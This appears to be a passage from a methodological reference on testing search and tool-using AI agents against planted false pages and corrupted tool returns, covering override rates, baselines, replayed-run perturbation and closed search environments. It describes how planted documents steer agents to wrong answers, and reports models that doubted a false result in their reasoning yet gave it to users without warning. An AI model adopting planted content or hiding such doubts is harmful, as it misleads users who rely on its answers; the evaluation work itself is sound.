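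The tester must also decide what counts as exposure to a false answer. In a set of traces from *Lazy Grounding*, snippets of the planted pages appeared in the search results in all 100 runs for both models that Zhang, Huang and colleagues compared. Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch opened at least one of the pages in 74 runs, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 2. The two models were therefore equally exposed if snippets count, but Gemini has almost no runs left to score if only opened pages do. Counting snippets is safer because a snippet can contain the answer, with the number of opened pages reported alongside.

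Denominators can differ even within one study. For the code executor, Yang and colleagues divided by all scheduled runs, including those that crashed or ended without a usable answer. This slightly lowers the rates for that tool, so comparisons with search are approximate.

### What the override rate depends on

A model that answers correctly without a tool may have guessed. If it has a 30% chance of guessing a question correctly on each attempt, it will get at least two of three attempts right 21.6% of the time and all three right 2.7% of the time. When such a model later accepts a false page, it is only giving up a guess, which is hardly a fault. In the sub-agent test, override was 49.4% for papers published after every model's training data ended, against 18.8% for older papers. No model could have known the new papers, so the models must have inferred their correct summaries from the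 titles.

The set of known questions also differs between models. *RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured override on 15 systems by changing one statement in a fixed passage. Of 1,000 medical exam questions in English, Mistral-7B answered 541 correctly without a passage and GPT-5.6 answered 912. Under one of the prompts, their override rates were 44.2% and 21.4%. Part of the gap could come from the questions, because GPT-5.6's larger set probably includes harder ones. For a fair comparison, the tester should use only questions that both models know and state how many there are.

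The prompt also has a large effect on the override rate. Zhou and colleagues compared an instruction to treat the documents as the main source of truth, even if they seem mistaken, with one that let the model's own knowledge prevail. The first instruction raised the override rate by 10.9 to 13.5 points on average across three question sets. On the set they report most fully, accuracy with unaltered passages changed by half a point or less in each group of models, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have shown the difference. A published override rate means little without the exact instruction about how far to trust the tool.

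A model can also reach an override rate of zero by ignoring every page it reads. Evaluations can distinguish such a model from a robust one by also reporting the share of questions it gets wrong without a tool but right with accurate evidence. In a separate check with 500 questions and two models of 8 billion parameters, Zhou and colleagues found that the stricter instruction raised harmful override by 14.0 and 9.7 points but did not clearly increase the share of answers corrected by accurate evidence.

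When test questions are so obscure that almost no model can answer them without searching, the override rate is calculated from only a few lucky guesses. *Lazy Grounding* instead divides runs by whether the agent answered correctly with clean search. On one benchmark, Tongyi DeepResearch gave the planted answer on 20.7% of the questions it had answered correctly with clean search and on 41.3% of those it had got wrong. The first figure measures how often the planted pages displaced an answer the agent could otherwise find, which is usually what testers of search agents want to know.

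### Doubts that do not reach the user

A model can notice a problem and still give a false final answer. Yang and colleagues examined the last piece of reasoning in runs where six models had adopted a false tool result. With the code executor, Qwen3-30B-Thinking questioned the result in 87.9% of these runs and mentioned the correct value in 73.0%, yet reported the false one. The larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking questioned the result in 96.0% of its runs. With search, the two models mentioned a conflict in 49.9% and 59.3% of these runs, respectively.

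The models almost never told the user about this doubt. Of the 731 search runs in which the smaller Qwen model adopted a confusable answer, only one included a warning. Across all 14 models, with search, the code executor, and every type of false content combined, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning. Muse Glimmer produced two-thirds of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

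The evidence on doubts is strongest for the Qwen models, which expose their full reasoning. OpenAI and Google supply only summaries, and often none. For Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with the code executor, only 3 of 214 adopting runs had a readable summary. The label for doubt also included remarks about rounding, formatting and failed execution. When Yang and colleagues checked the automatic labels for search against human ones, about 16% of the doubts the judge found were false alarms. Correcting for these problems could lower the Qwen figures somewhat, but they can't explain hundreds of runs in which the reasoning contains the correct value and the answer gives the false one.

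The prompts may partly explain why models didn't report conflicts. They asked for a short answer on the final line and didn't ask the model to mention conflicts, although it could have added a warning above that line. For arithmetic, the prompt also told the model to use the executor, which a model might read as an order to report whatever the tool returned. The setting seems to matter, since models rarely accepted the same wrong numbers when a user supplied them in the prompt.

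Hedging is a poor measure of whether a model has resisted misleading evidence. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blindly Trust It* that Qwen2.5-7B failed more often when the text of its first step contained more hedging. A tester who counted hedging as resistance would therefore give credit to some of the worst runs. It is better to score whether the final answer adopts the misleading evidence, and to record separately whether it warns the user, because a user who is warned can at least check a wrong answer.

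### A baseline inside the same loop

None of the measures so far shows whether the model would be more accurate without search. The accuracy drop compares bad search with good search, and a model can lose half its score to bad pages and still do better than it would without search. Checking this requires comparing the model's score with Acc(none), and the result can depend heavily on how the tester obtains Acc(none).

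In Fasolino's controls, Llama-3.1-8B answered 77.6% of the questions correctly with clean passages. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% correctly. With three true but irrelevant passages and the usual instruction to answer only from the context, it declined every question and scored 0%. Clean retrieval therefore lowered accuracy by 6 points relative to the no-passage baseline, but raised it by 78 points relative to the irrelevant-passage baseline. The model had the same knowledge in both baselines, but only the no-passage prompt let it use that knowledge. The baseline should therefore let the model rely on its own knowledge to the same extent as the deployed system does.

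Asking the question without any tool removes the tool loop as well as the evidence. The loop has its own effects, because the model has to write queries in the right format, keep track of steps and decide when to stop. Zhang, Wan and colleagues kept the loop fixed and changed only what the tools returned, which was either the requested evidence, no task evidence, or paragraphs from other pages supplied with the same question. In every condition, the agent could search, look up text on a page or finish, within eight steps and with the same prompt and decoding settings.

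On 300 HotpotQA questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 44.8 F1 when its searches returned clean results, 22.3 when they returned nothing and 4.7 when they returned off-target results. F1 measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100, so answering "Mississippi" when the reference is "McComb, Mississippi" scores 67. On 100 of these questions, GPT-4o scored 65.8, 52.7 and 2.8 in the same three conditions. Both models did far worse with off-target results than with no results. Qwen also did worse than with no results, scoring 9.5, when its searches could reach only pages that were related to the question but lacked the supporting facts.

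Zhang, Wan and colleagues call the off-target returns misleading, but the paragraphs are ordinary encyclopedia text and would count as distractors here. The models seem mostly to have kept searching or given no definite answer, rather than accepted false information. GPT-4o took an average of 7.81 steps with off-target returns, close to the limit of eight, so many runs probably ended while it was still searching. On FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, Qwen2.5-7B chose the right label 11.0% of the time with off-target returns, well below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. A model that gave up on the useless results and answered from memory would have scored about as well as the baseline.

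The loop also affected the baseline. Qwen2.5-7B answered 73 of the 300 HotpotQA questions correctly when asked directly, but only 60 inside the loop without evidence. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.9 F1 inside the loop, more likely because it failed to stop searching and answer than because it knew so little. The in-loop baseline is right for isolating the effect of what the search returns, but a developer who could switch search off should also measure the model without the loop.

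### How much of the search must be good

With the three scores, a tester can estimate how reliable a search tool has to be before it is worth using. The calculation is this reference's arithmetic and doesn't appear in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. Suppose that a share r of questions gets clean returns throughout and the rest get bad returns throughout. Writing clean, none and bad for the three scores, the expected score with search is r × clean + (1 − r) × bad. This exceeds the score without evidence when

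r > (none − bad) / (clean − bad)

For Qwen2.5-7B, the threshold is (22.3 − 4.7) / (44.8 − 4.7), or about 44%. For GPT-4o, it is (52.7 − 2.8) / (65.8 − 2.8), or about 79%. The table gives the thresholds for all the main comparisons and for a small test that used a faulty calculator on grade-school arithmetic problems. HotpotQA scores are F1, and the others are accuracy.

| Task and model | Clean | None | Bad | Clean share needed |
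|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 11.4 | 0.3 | 27% |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 | 44% |
| HotpotQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 7% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 | 79% |
| FEVER, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 | 77% |
| FEVER, Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 | 61% |
| Calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 | 55% |

Better parametric knowledge raises the threshold because the model has less to gain from good pages and more to lose from bad ones. Clean search adds 13.1 points to GPT-4o's baseline, while off-target search subtracts 49.9, so GPT-4o needs almost four questions with clean search to make up for one with off-target search. Qwen2.5-7B gains 22.5 points and loses 17.6, so one question with clean search more than makes up for one with off-target search. Llama's threshold of 7% comes from its implausibly low baseline and isn't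 evidence that off-target search is safe.

Knowledge raises the share of clean returns needed to make search worthwhile only because it gave these models so little protection against bad returns. If GPT-4o had scored 40 with bad returns instead of 2.8, this threshold would fall from 79% to 49%. A model that always recovered its own answer when the evidence was useless would score the same with bad returns as with none, so any share of clean returns would make search worthwhile.

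Search can lose much of its value well before it reaches the threshold. If 90% of questions got clean returns, GPT-4o would score about 59.5 with search, 6.8 points higher than with no evidence. That is roughly half the 13.1-point gain that a test with only clean returns would show.

The formula assumes that the returns for a question are either all good or all bad. Real searches return a mix, and Qwen2.5-7B recovered most of its clean score when only its first search went wrong. The threshold will therefore be too high for a search engine that makes occasional mistakes, and is more accurate when a topic has only bad pages or the whole tool has failed. The formula also assumes that bad returns are equally likely on questions the model can answer without search and on those it can't. The true threshold is lower if search fails mostly on obscure questions, which the model had little chance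 of answering correctly anyway, and higher if bad pages cluster on questions about popular subjects that the model could have answered alone.

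## Changing one result in a recorded run

Fixed-trajectory perturbation measures how much damage one bad page does in a search with mostly good returns. A tester takes a recorded run that ended correctly, alters one tool return and observes what the model does from that point. In the frozen version, the model must answer immediately after the altered return. In the resumed version, it can keep searching with tools that return unaltered results.

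### The procedure

In the recorded perfume run, the second of three searches returned Britney Spears's birthplace, McComb. To test the effect of a false birthplace, the tester would do the following:

1. Run the model on many questions with unaltered tools, save the full trajectories and keep those that end in a correct answer. A run that failed anyway can't show what a bad page would have cost.
2. Find the return that the answer depends on, which here is the second. In HotpotQA a program can do this, because the dataset lists the supporting facts for each question.
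3. Cut the run right after that return and discard the rest. The third query names McComb, so leaving it in would give the model the answer in its own words.
4. Replace the return with the page that says New Orleans, in the same format and at the same length.
5. Ask for the final answer at once (frozen), or let the model continue with honest tools (resumed).
6. Repeat step 5 with the original return in place.

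The last step, repeating the run with the original page, is necessary even though the recorded run succeeded. Most models choose their words partly at random, and the tester kept only the successes. If a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly from this point with the original page, about 20% of the repeats will fail. Without the repeats, the tester would blame the false page for failures that would have happened anyway. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) includes this comparison by starting paired runs from the same task state and showing the agent a current, outdated or empty observation while the environment stays the same.

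The tester should also read what comes before the cut. If the model had written "I think she was born in McComb" before its second search, that sentence would work against the planted page. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* tested a similar conflict by placing a model's own earlier wrong answer in the conversation as a confident statement by the assistant, then supplying passages that contained the right answer. The statement lowered the accuracy of Nemotron-3-Nano, an open model from Nvidia, by 16.1 points compared with the same passages alone.

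The tester can also replace the chosen return with an empty result to check that it mattered. If the model still answers correctly, it either learned the answer in training or found it elsewhere in the history. The tester should label these runs but keep them, because measuring the override rate requires questions that the model can answer without the tool.

### The effect that each version measures

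Let h be everything before the altered return, including the question, the model's reasoning, its queries and the earlier returns. Let o be the original return and o′ its replacement. For one recorded run,

effect(h) = P(correct | h, o) − P(correct | h, o′)

The frozen version estimates both probabilities for an immediate answer, and the resumed version estimates them for the answer at the end of the continued run. Both versions estimate the effect of one return given everything before it. Because the query is the same on both sides, this is more informative than comparing runs that retrieved a bad page with runs that didn't, where a poor query could have caused both the bad page and the wrong answer.

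An average over many runs applies only to histories like those tested, which this model produced on questions it got right. It doesn't show how often live search would return a page like the substituted one. The effect may also vary a lot between histories. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that tool evidence did most of its harm when the model already had more support for its answer than the tool could be expected to provide, while the same willingness to revise helped when the model's answer was weak.

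For this reason, it helps to ask for an answer both before and after the tool returns its output. *ToolGate* (2026) did this with agents that answer questions about images. In 309 calls, the agent's answer before the call was right and the tool's output was wrong. In 43 of these (13.9%), the agent gave a wrong answer after reading the output. An automatic annotator identified the tool errors. The tools made them on their own, so there was no matching run with a correct output, and the agent might have changed its answer anyway in some of the 43 cases.

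The frozen version takes little compute and measures the model's immediate response to the false text. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) used a similar design for single tool calls, in which the model had to give its final result right after reading the altered output. Across seven models, altered outputs were the main cause of lost accuracy, ahead of altered tool descriptions, unclear requests and execution faults. For a chain of searches, however, a frozen test makes sense only once the model has everything else it needs. After the first perfume search, even the original search result doesn't give the model a birthplace, so forcing an answer would mostly test its parametric knowledge.

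The resumed version is closer to how people use these systems, because later searches can correct the error or make it worse. If the altered second return gives New Orleans as Spears's birthplace, another search on Spears will probably find McComb. But if the altered first return names Beyoncé as the perfume's maker, even accurate pages on Beyoncé's birthplace will support the wrong answer. A false fact in the middle of a chain may therefore be harder to correct than a false final fact, so the tester should report the two separately.

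A model can recover by getting new information or by reconsidering what it already has. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* tests these separately. A refresh gives the agent the current observation, while replanning prompts it to reconsider using only what is already in its context. The experimenters also vary how many actions the agent takes before a refresh or replanning. A resumed search run mixes the two kinds of recovery, and the model decides whether and when to try them.

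Before counting a resumed run as a failure to recover, the tester should check that recovery was possible. If the altered page was the only one in the collection with the answer, the agent can't find the answer even with tools that return accurate results. *SecondChance* (2026) recorded whether errors could be fixed at the points where agents had to correct them. On three sets of tool-use tasks, agents that received help with a plan made 151 corrections, 148 of them at points with a demonstrated fix. No run corrected an error that the researchers had proved impossible to fix.

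Some resumed runs never produce an answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* gave Nemotron a passage that settled the question and let it continue searching. In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron used up its search budget without answering. A frozen test would have missed this failure because it requires an answer. A tester who resumes runs has to count these failures separately from runs in which the model adopted the false claim.

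### How often models recover from one bad return

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* directly tests the resumed version. The researchers started with successful HotpotQA runs, replaced one tool result that the answer depended on, and let the model continue with unaltered tools. They produced 3,175 altered runs with three models and six types of alteration. Of the runs they judged, 87.5% still ended in the correct answer. In 54.8%, the model reached the correct answer without acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. If both percentages refer to all judged runs, the model did not acknowledge the wrong evidence in about 63% of the runs that ended correctly.

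Recovery depended most on the model. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of runs, depending on the condition, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%. If these ranges cover the six types of alteration, the type changed a model's recovery rate by a few points, while the two models were at least 16 points apart. The type had more effect on whether the models noticed the problem. They often noticed missing or obviously irrelevant evidence, but usually missed false evidence written in fluent prose.

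A model can recover from a false page without noticing that it is false if it already knows the answer, or if its next search returns a true page that it follows without comparing the two. Prior knowledge is a serious possibility on HotpotQA, where GPT-4o scored 52.7 F1 in the matched loop with no evidence. A tester could separate these explanations by resuming the same altered runs with tools that return nothing. Models that still recovered would be relying on their own knowledge or on earlier pages, and models that now failed must have needed the later searches.

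The distinction matters because the 87.5% recovery rate depends on the other tool results being accurate. A model that recovers only because the next page is accurate wouldn't recover if that page repeated the falsehood. Choosing successful runs also tends to raise the recovery rate, because it leaves out questions that the model couldn't answer even with good evidence. But some of the remaining 12.5% might have failed with the original result too.

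### One bad return or many

Zhang, Wan and colleagues compared a single bad search with persistent bad searches. In one condition, they made Qwen2.5-7B's first search return a page that was related to the HotpotQA question but lacked the supporting facts, and later searches worked normally. In the other, every search could return only such pages. The table gives the results alongside the two baselines.

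| Search returns | Exact match | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All clean | 33.7 | 44.8 |
| First bad, later ones clean | 29.7 | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| Related but unhelpful throughout | 6.7 | 9.5 |

One bad search lowered F1 by 5.7 points, and persistent bad searches lowered it by 35.3. Even with one bad search, the model did far better than it did without evidence, so searching was still worthwhile.

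The researchers didn't use recorded runs for this test, but the comparison is close to a fixed-trajectory perturbation. The model always chose its most probable next word, so its first query should be the same in every condition, and the runs should differ only from the first search results onward. Unlike *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, the test includes questions that the model gets wrong even with clean search. The bad pages were distractors, so the 39.1 doesn't show how well the model would recover from a page that states a wrong answer.

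Zhang, Wan and colleagues also report that corrupting only the first search result caused much of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B's performance, a pattern they call concentrated anchoring. This is hard to reconcile with the table, where one bad first search causes only 16% of the loss from persistent bad searches. GPT-4o was much more robust to a single bad first result, though its performance collapsed when every search result was bad.

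The results may differ because of the inserted text or the scoring. The anchoring test counted a run as successful if its F1 was at least 0.6, while the table averages F1 over all runs. The table is better evidence on recovery because its conditions and scores are explicit. The anchoring result is still a reason to test the first return separately, especially with small models.

To see how much the first step determines the outcome, they trained a simple classifier to predict failure from features such as the length of the first query and its word overlap with the returned page. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that the classifier assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.796 on runs with clean or persistently bad returns, but only 0.516 on runs with one bad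 search followed by clean ones.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues conclude that early bad evidence doesn't determine the outcome if clean evidence can follow. That is probably right, but the classifier adds little support. In its training data, a bad first page meant all later pages were bad too, so the classifier could predict many failures just by recognizing a bad page. In the recoverable condition, every first page was bad, so recognizing one couldn't help predict which runs would fail.

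### Continuing a history that another model wrote

A tester can compare two models by recording runs with one and giving the same histories to both. Both models then see the same evidence, but the second has to continue from queries it might never have written and reasoning it might not accept. If it does badly, the cause could be the false page or the unfamiliar history.

*Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives a way to separate who wrote the history from who continues it. It uses the method to compare a model before and after training, but the arithmetic works for any two models, A and B. Let d_A(x) be the probability that A produces the partial run x, and V_A(x) the score A can expect if it continues from x. A's overall score J_A is the sum of d_A(x) × V_A(x) over all partial runs of a given length, and likewise for B. The difference between them is

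J_B − J_A = Σ [d_B(x) − d_A(x)] V_A(x) + Σ d_B(x) [V_B(x) − V_A(x)]

The first sum changes the histories, with A continuing all of them. The second uses only B's histories and changes which model continues them. To estimate both, the tester needs A to continue some of B's runs.

A full comparison has each model continue both sets of histories. In an invented example, A recovers from a false page in 80% of its own runs and 70% of B's, while B recovers in 85% of its own and 65% of A's. Each model looks 15 points better than the other on its own histories, but both average 75% over the two sets. The only clear result is that each does worse with the other's histories, and a tester with only one set would have mistaken this for a difference in robustness.

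A full comparison isn't always possible. OpenAI and Google don't release their models' full reasoning, so an outside tester can't put it back into a recorded run. Models also use different formats for tool calls, and a history in the wrong format may confuse a model for reasons unrelated to the content. The tester can translate the calls and leave out the reasoning for every model, but this also changes the history that a model wrote itself.

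Evidence on how much unfamiliar histories matter is limited. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to finish solutions that a Qwen model had started. Qwen's beginnings were less typical of Llama's writing than Llama's own, but they worked equally well for training. This is only mildly reassuring for a test, where a model can't adapt to another model's style as it can in training.

Using only each model's own history avoids the problem, but it means that models are tested on different questions. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* gave each model a wrong answer that the model itself had produced without evidence. Because the models had failed on different questions, there were 285 usable questions for Qwen3.5 and 542 for Gemma. A difference between the models' results may then come partly from the questions rather than from how the models react. Testers can also report results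 on the shared questions, although there may be few of them.

### Tool return, user message or context

Chat models receive text with markers that identify its source, such as the user, the assistant or a tool. A tester replaying a run could put the altered text in the tool's slot or paste it into an ordinary prompt. Yang and colleagues compared placements in six models, supplying the same kind of false content as a tool return, as information from the user or as text under a context header. Each cell in the table gives the adoption rate followed by the override rate.

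| Presentation | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool return | 75.4% / 66.7% | 39.0% / 26.0% | 40.2% / 39.4% |
| User message | 77.4% / 71.1% | 36.7% / 25.6% | 1.8% / 0.2% |
| Context header | 82.7% / 78.9% | 37.4% / 27.1% | 3.8% / 1.5% |

For the code executor, models adopted the false numbers more than 20 times as often from a tool return as from a user message. A tester who pasted the numbers into the prompt would have concluded that models almost never accept them. For the sub-agent, how the false result was presented made little difference. For search, models also showed no special trust in tool returns, and they adopted the false result most often when it appeared under a context header.

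The likely reason is that the models could do most of the arithmetic themselves. When a user supplied a wrong result, they could ignore it and calculate the answer. In the tool loop, they had the tool do the calculation and often reported the result it returned. They could not check who the current German chancellor is, or what a paper says, in a similar way from the text they were given.

However, the gap can't be attributed to the label on the text alone. Yang and colleagues note that the conditions also differed in access to tools and in the structure of the interaction. In the tool-return condition, the model had written the code and could run it again, while in the other two it was given the result from the start. To isolate the label's effect, a tester would need to keep the tools and conversation the same and move only the false text from one slot to another.

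It is also hard to separate the effect of who makes a claim from the effect of how it is worded. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, a user message that confidently stated the wrong answer and asked for confirmation lowered Nemotron's accuracy by 32.9 points, about twice the loss from the assistant's confident statement. But the user's message was also more insistent, so the extra loss could come from the wording. The same message lowered gpt-oss's accuracy by 12.6 points, and when gpt-oss stopped answering correctly, it abstained more often than it repeated the user's claim.

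### The model's own search or someone else's

A replay can also change how a model judges accurate but useless results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Inertia to Objectivity*, tested whether models judge search results less critically when the query appears to be their own. They call this tendency inertia bias. A model with this bias would keep opening pages from a poor search when it should write a better query.

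To build the test, the researchers had Qwen3-Max write factual questions with search queries, then ran the queries on Google. Three people read the titles and summaries of the results and decided what a searcher should do next. The researchers kept only the items on which all three agreed. In 245 of these, the results were clearly irrelevant and the right step was to search again. In another 209, at least one page looked worth opening.

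Each model was given the same results in two forms, with the same system prompt. In one, the conversation showed the model calling the search tool and receiving the results. In the other, the results appeared as reference material, with no sign that the model had searched. On the 245 items with irrelevant results, almost all the models did about 15% to 30% better when the search didn't appear to be their own. Even then, they rarely made the right choice more than 90% of the time.

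Qwen3-Max wrote the queries, so the other models were judging searches that the conversation only attributed to them. This attribution is enough to produce the bias, and a model given another model's history may treat those searches as its own. The experiment doesn't show whether the bias would be stronger for queries the model had written itself.

The gap could also reflect a general habit of opening pages whenever the conversation looks like a tool loop. Searching again was always right on the 245 items, so results on those items alone cannot separate this habit from poor judgment. But the habit would raise scores on the 209 items where opening a page was right, so the two sets need to be read together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found that, in either form, GPT-4o strongly preferred to open pages.

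They also checked whether the content of the results could explain which judgments changed. Simple surface features of the results predicted the changes no better than chance (AUC about 0.50), so obvious features of the text are unlikely to be the explanation, but subtler differences in content could still matter. Fixed-trajectory tests should keep the original tool-call format in the replay. Pasting a recorded run into one prompt as a transcript makes the model an observer, and it may then reject bad results that it would have followed in its own search.

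## Testing whole searches in a controlled environment

A controlled search environment is a closed collection of documents with its own search engine. The model writes every query and decides when to stop, while the tester knows which documents are true, which are planted and where they rank. A replayed run starts from a history the tester chose, so it can't show whether the model would have found the false page through its own searches, or whether it would already have read an accurate page by then. In live search, the model chooses its own path, but the tester doesn't control what it finds.

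For the perfume question, the tester could add the New Orleans page to a collection that also holds accurate pages on Britney Spears. The model answers the question with and without the added page. Over many such questions, the drop in accuracy reflects all the harm done by the false pages, whether the model believes them, stops searching earlier because of them, or writes a worse next query.

### The design choices

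Three studies built such environments in very different ways. *Synthetic Web* (Shah and Ozgur, 2026) uses small, invented webs of news sites, blogs and research pages. *DRNoise* (2026) adds hand-written business records to the BrowseComp-Plus document collection. *DeepStress* (Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet, 2026) replaces the search engine with a language model that writes a new document for each query.

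| Choice | Shah and Ozgur | *DRNoise* | Rousseau and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | All synthetic | Invented records among existing documents | Synthetic, written during the run |
| Rank of the bad page | Top of the first search | Wherever the search engine puts it | The only result |
| Number of bad pages | One added | One added | 0%, 50% or 100% of returns |
| Can the model reach the truth? | Yes, in several articles | Yes, by combining records | Not when all returns are false or irrelevant |
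| Search budget | 100 rounds | 100 steps | 100 calls |

Synthetic documents prevent the model from answering from what it learned in training, and the tester knows every fact in them. Existing documents are more realistic, but the model may have seen them in training, and they may contain errors that nobody has labelled.

Fixing the planted page's rank guarantees that it appears in the model's search results. Letting the search engine rank the page is closer to normal use, but the tester then has to count the runs in which it appeared. The number of planted pages also matters because accurate pages can outweigh one false page, but several false pages that agree may look like confirmation.

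If the model can find the correct answer, a wrong answer means that its search or reasoning failed. If it can't, abstaining is often the best response, and the scoring should allow for that. The call budget should be large enough that models rarely run out. Rousseau and colleagues found that rankings by accuracy became reasonably stable only after about 50 calls.

### One false page at the top

Shah and Ozgur had GPT-5 generate four invented worlds, with 15,476 articles on 77 websites and a record of the true facts. They asked GPT-5 each candidate question four times without tools and dropped any it answered correctly at least twice, which left 587 questions. Each search returned ten titles with snippets and domain names, and the model could open any article. In the adversarial condition, a program put one false article, written for the question's topic, at the top of the first search's results.

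One question is about the maximum penalty per violation under an invented law on autonomous agents. At least four articles give the correct figure, $2.5 million. The planted article gives $8.7 million, cites a study that doesn't exist and calls the correct figure an error from an early draft. Its title, "What the Treasury Doesn't Want You to Know About DPALD", might have made a careful reader suspicious. GPT-4o searched once, opened this article and answered $8.7 million with 90% confidence.

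The table gives accuracy over ten attempts at each question.

| Model | Without the planted article | With it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 46.9 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 31.7 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 30.7 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 23.4 |

Two smaller models, o4-mini and o1-mini, scored below 1% in both conditions, so their accuracy could hardly fall. All six models are from OpenAI and date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better.

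The planted article barely changed how much the models searched. GPT-5 averaged 6.45 tool calls (searches and opened articles) without it and 6.61 with it. The models' stated confidence also stayed high while their accuracy fell sharply. The prompt had told them to be skeptical and to compare several sources, so a general warning wasn't enough to prevent this.

People did much better with the same search tool. On 50 questions from one world, they scored 98% without the planted article and 93% with it, which shows that the questions were still answerable. But participants answered each question both with and without the article, so some may have remembered an answer from the version without it.

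The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from the article's position. Shah and Ozgur suggest that models trust the top result too much, but they put the article only at the top. A tester could move the same article to fifth place and, in a separate condition, put a harmless article first. Shah and Ozgur also call their result a lower bound on vulnerability, but for a single page it is probably closer to an upper bound, since a model could more easily miss a lower-ranked page.

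The comparison condition also contained falsehoods. Low-credibility sites made up 43% of the websites, and the generator wrote false claims into the articles on each topic, so GPT-5's 65.1% already includes any harm from those claims. The drop measures the effect of adding one more false article in the most prominent position. The main results don't distinguish answers that adopted that article's claim from other errors.

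### A direct falsehood against scattered records

In the penalty example, a model needs only one accurate article to find the correct figure. *DRNoise* uses 100 tasks in which no single record contains the answer. Each task has two sets of records that lead to the same answer. The misleading condition adds one ordinary-looking document that states a wrong answer outright.

One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate at the end of March 2024 and made all three of its deliveries that month on time. The correct answer is Brindle Components, which the model can find by combining a vendor directory, certification dates and shipment records, or by using payment records and gate logs. The added document is a short trade-publication review that names Orison Fabrication instead. Other tasks require the model to add up costs, rank candidates or find a date.

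The researchers tested five models in a ReAct-style loop, where each search returned excerpts from five documents. They report conditional deference, which covers only the tasks that a model solved without the false document. It is the share of those tasks that the model answered with the planted value when the document was present. This is close to an adoption rate on questions that the model can answer by searching. The table gives averages over three runs.

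| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B solved only about 13 tasks to begin with, so its small drop isn't a sign of robustness. The other four models gave the planted value on almost all the tasks they no longer solved. On the ten yes-or-no tasks, any wrong answer counts as deferring to the planted value, but these tasks are too few to explain the result.

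GPT-5.4 also fell from 70.0% to 22.0% in MiroFlow, a different research-agent program, so the loop isn't the only cause. The problem also persisted when the researchers replaced the vector-based search with keyword search. In that test, GPT-5.4 solved only 23 tasks without the false document, and it gave the planted answer on all 23 when the document was present.

Conditional deference varied with the apparent source of the false claim. In a single run with GPT-5.4, it was 84.0% for a trade review, 82.7% for an official audit report and 54.3% for an anonymous forum post. The forum post also hedged its claim, so the difference may come from the wording as well as the source.

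Replacing one set of records with a report that stated the correct answer helped more, raising GPT-5.4's accuracy from 12% to 63% and lowering conditional deference to 35.8%. Much of the damage therefore depends on the true answer taking several searches to find while the false answer takes one. That difference is realistic for an auditor reading ledgers, but much less so for a question such as where Spears was born, which many accurate pages answer directly.

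### Trustworthiness, relevance and factuality

A bad page can look unreliable, miss the point or state falsehoods, and many real pages do more than one of these. Rousseau and colleagues varied the three properties separately. When an agent sent a query, Gemma-4-31B wrote a document of about 100 words in reply. (AgentNoiseBench, as Rousseau and colleagues describe it, corrupts or replaces the tool outputs directly.)

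The researchers varied the share of documents that were trustworthy, relevant or true, lowering one share at a time to 50% or 0% and keeping the other two at 100%. For a query about Debussy's orchestral style, for example, an untrustworthy document gave accurate information in the style of a gossip site. An irrelevant one accurately described the siege of Sparta, and a false one described Debussy as a Baroque composer who invented the rules of the fugue. The researchers tested 12 systems, each on 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from BrowseComp-Plus.

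When all the documents were good, the systems on average answered 65.8% of questions correctly and 19.3% incorrectly. The table gives the averages, calculated from each system's published results, when one property was lowered.

| Property lowered | Correct at 50% | Correct at 0% | Incorrect at 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 64.7% | 56.8% | 18.7% |
| Relevance | 58.3% | 17.7% | 36.8% |
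| Factuality | 47.5% | 17.1% | 49.4% |

In the remaining runs, the system abstained, ran out of searches or gave no readable answer. The last column is approximate because another table in the paper counts more of these answers as abstentions and gives an incorrect share 3 to 7 points lower.

Accuracy fell by almost the same amount when all the documents were irrelevant as when all were false, since neither kind contains the correct answer. When only half the documents were bad, the model could still find the answer, and accuracy fell by 7.5 points if the bad ones were irrelevant and 18.3 points if they were false. A model can search again after an irrelevant document, but a false one gives it an answer it may accept without searching further. Whether the bad documents are false or irrelevant therefore matters most in the mixed condition, which is also the most like ordinary search.

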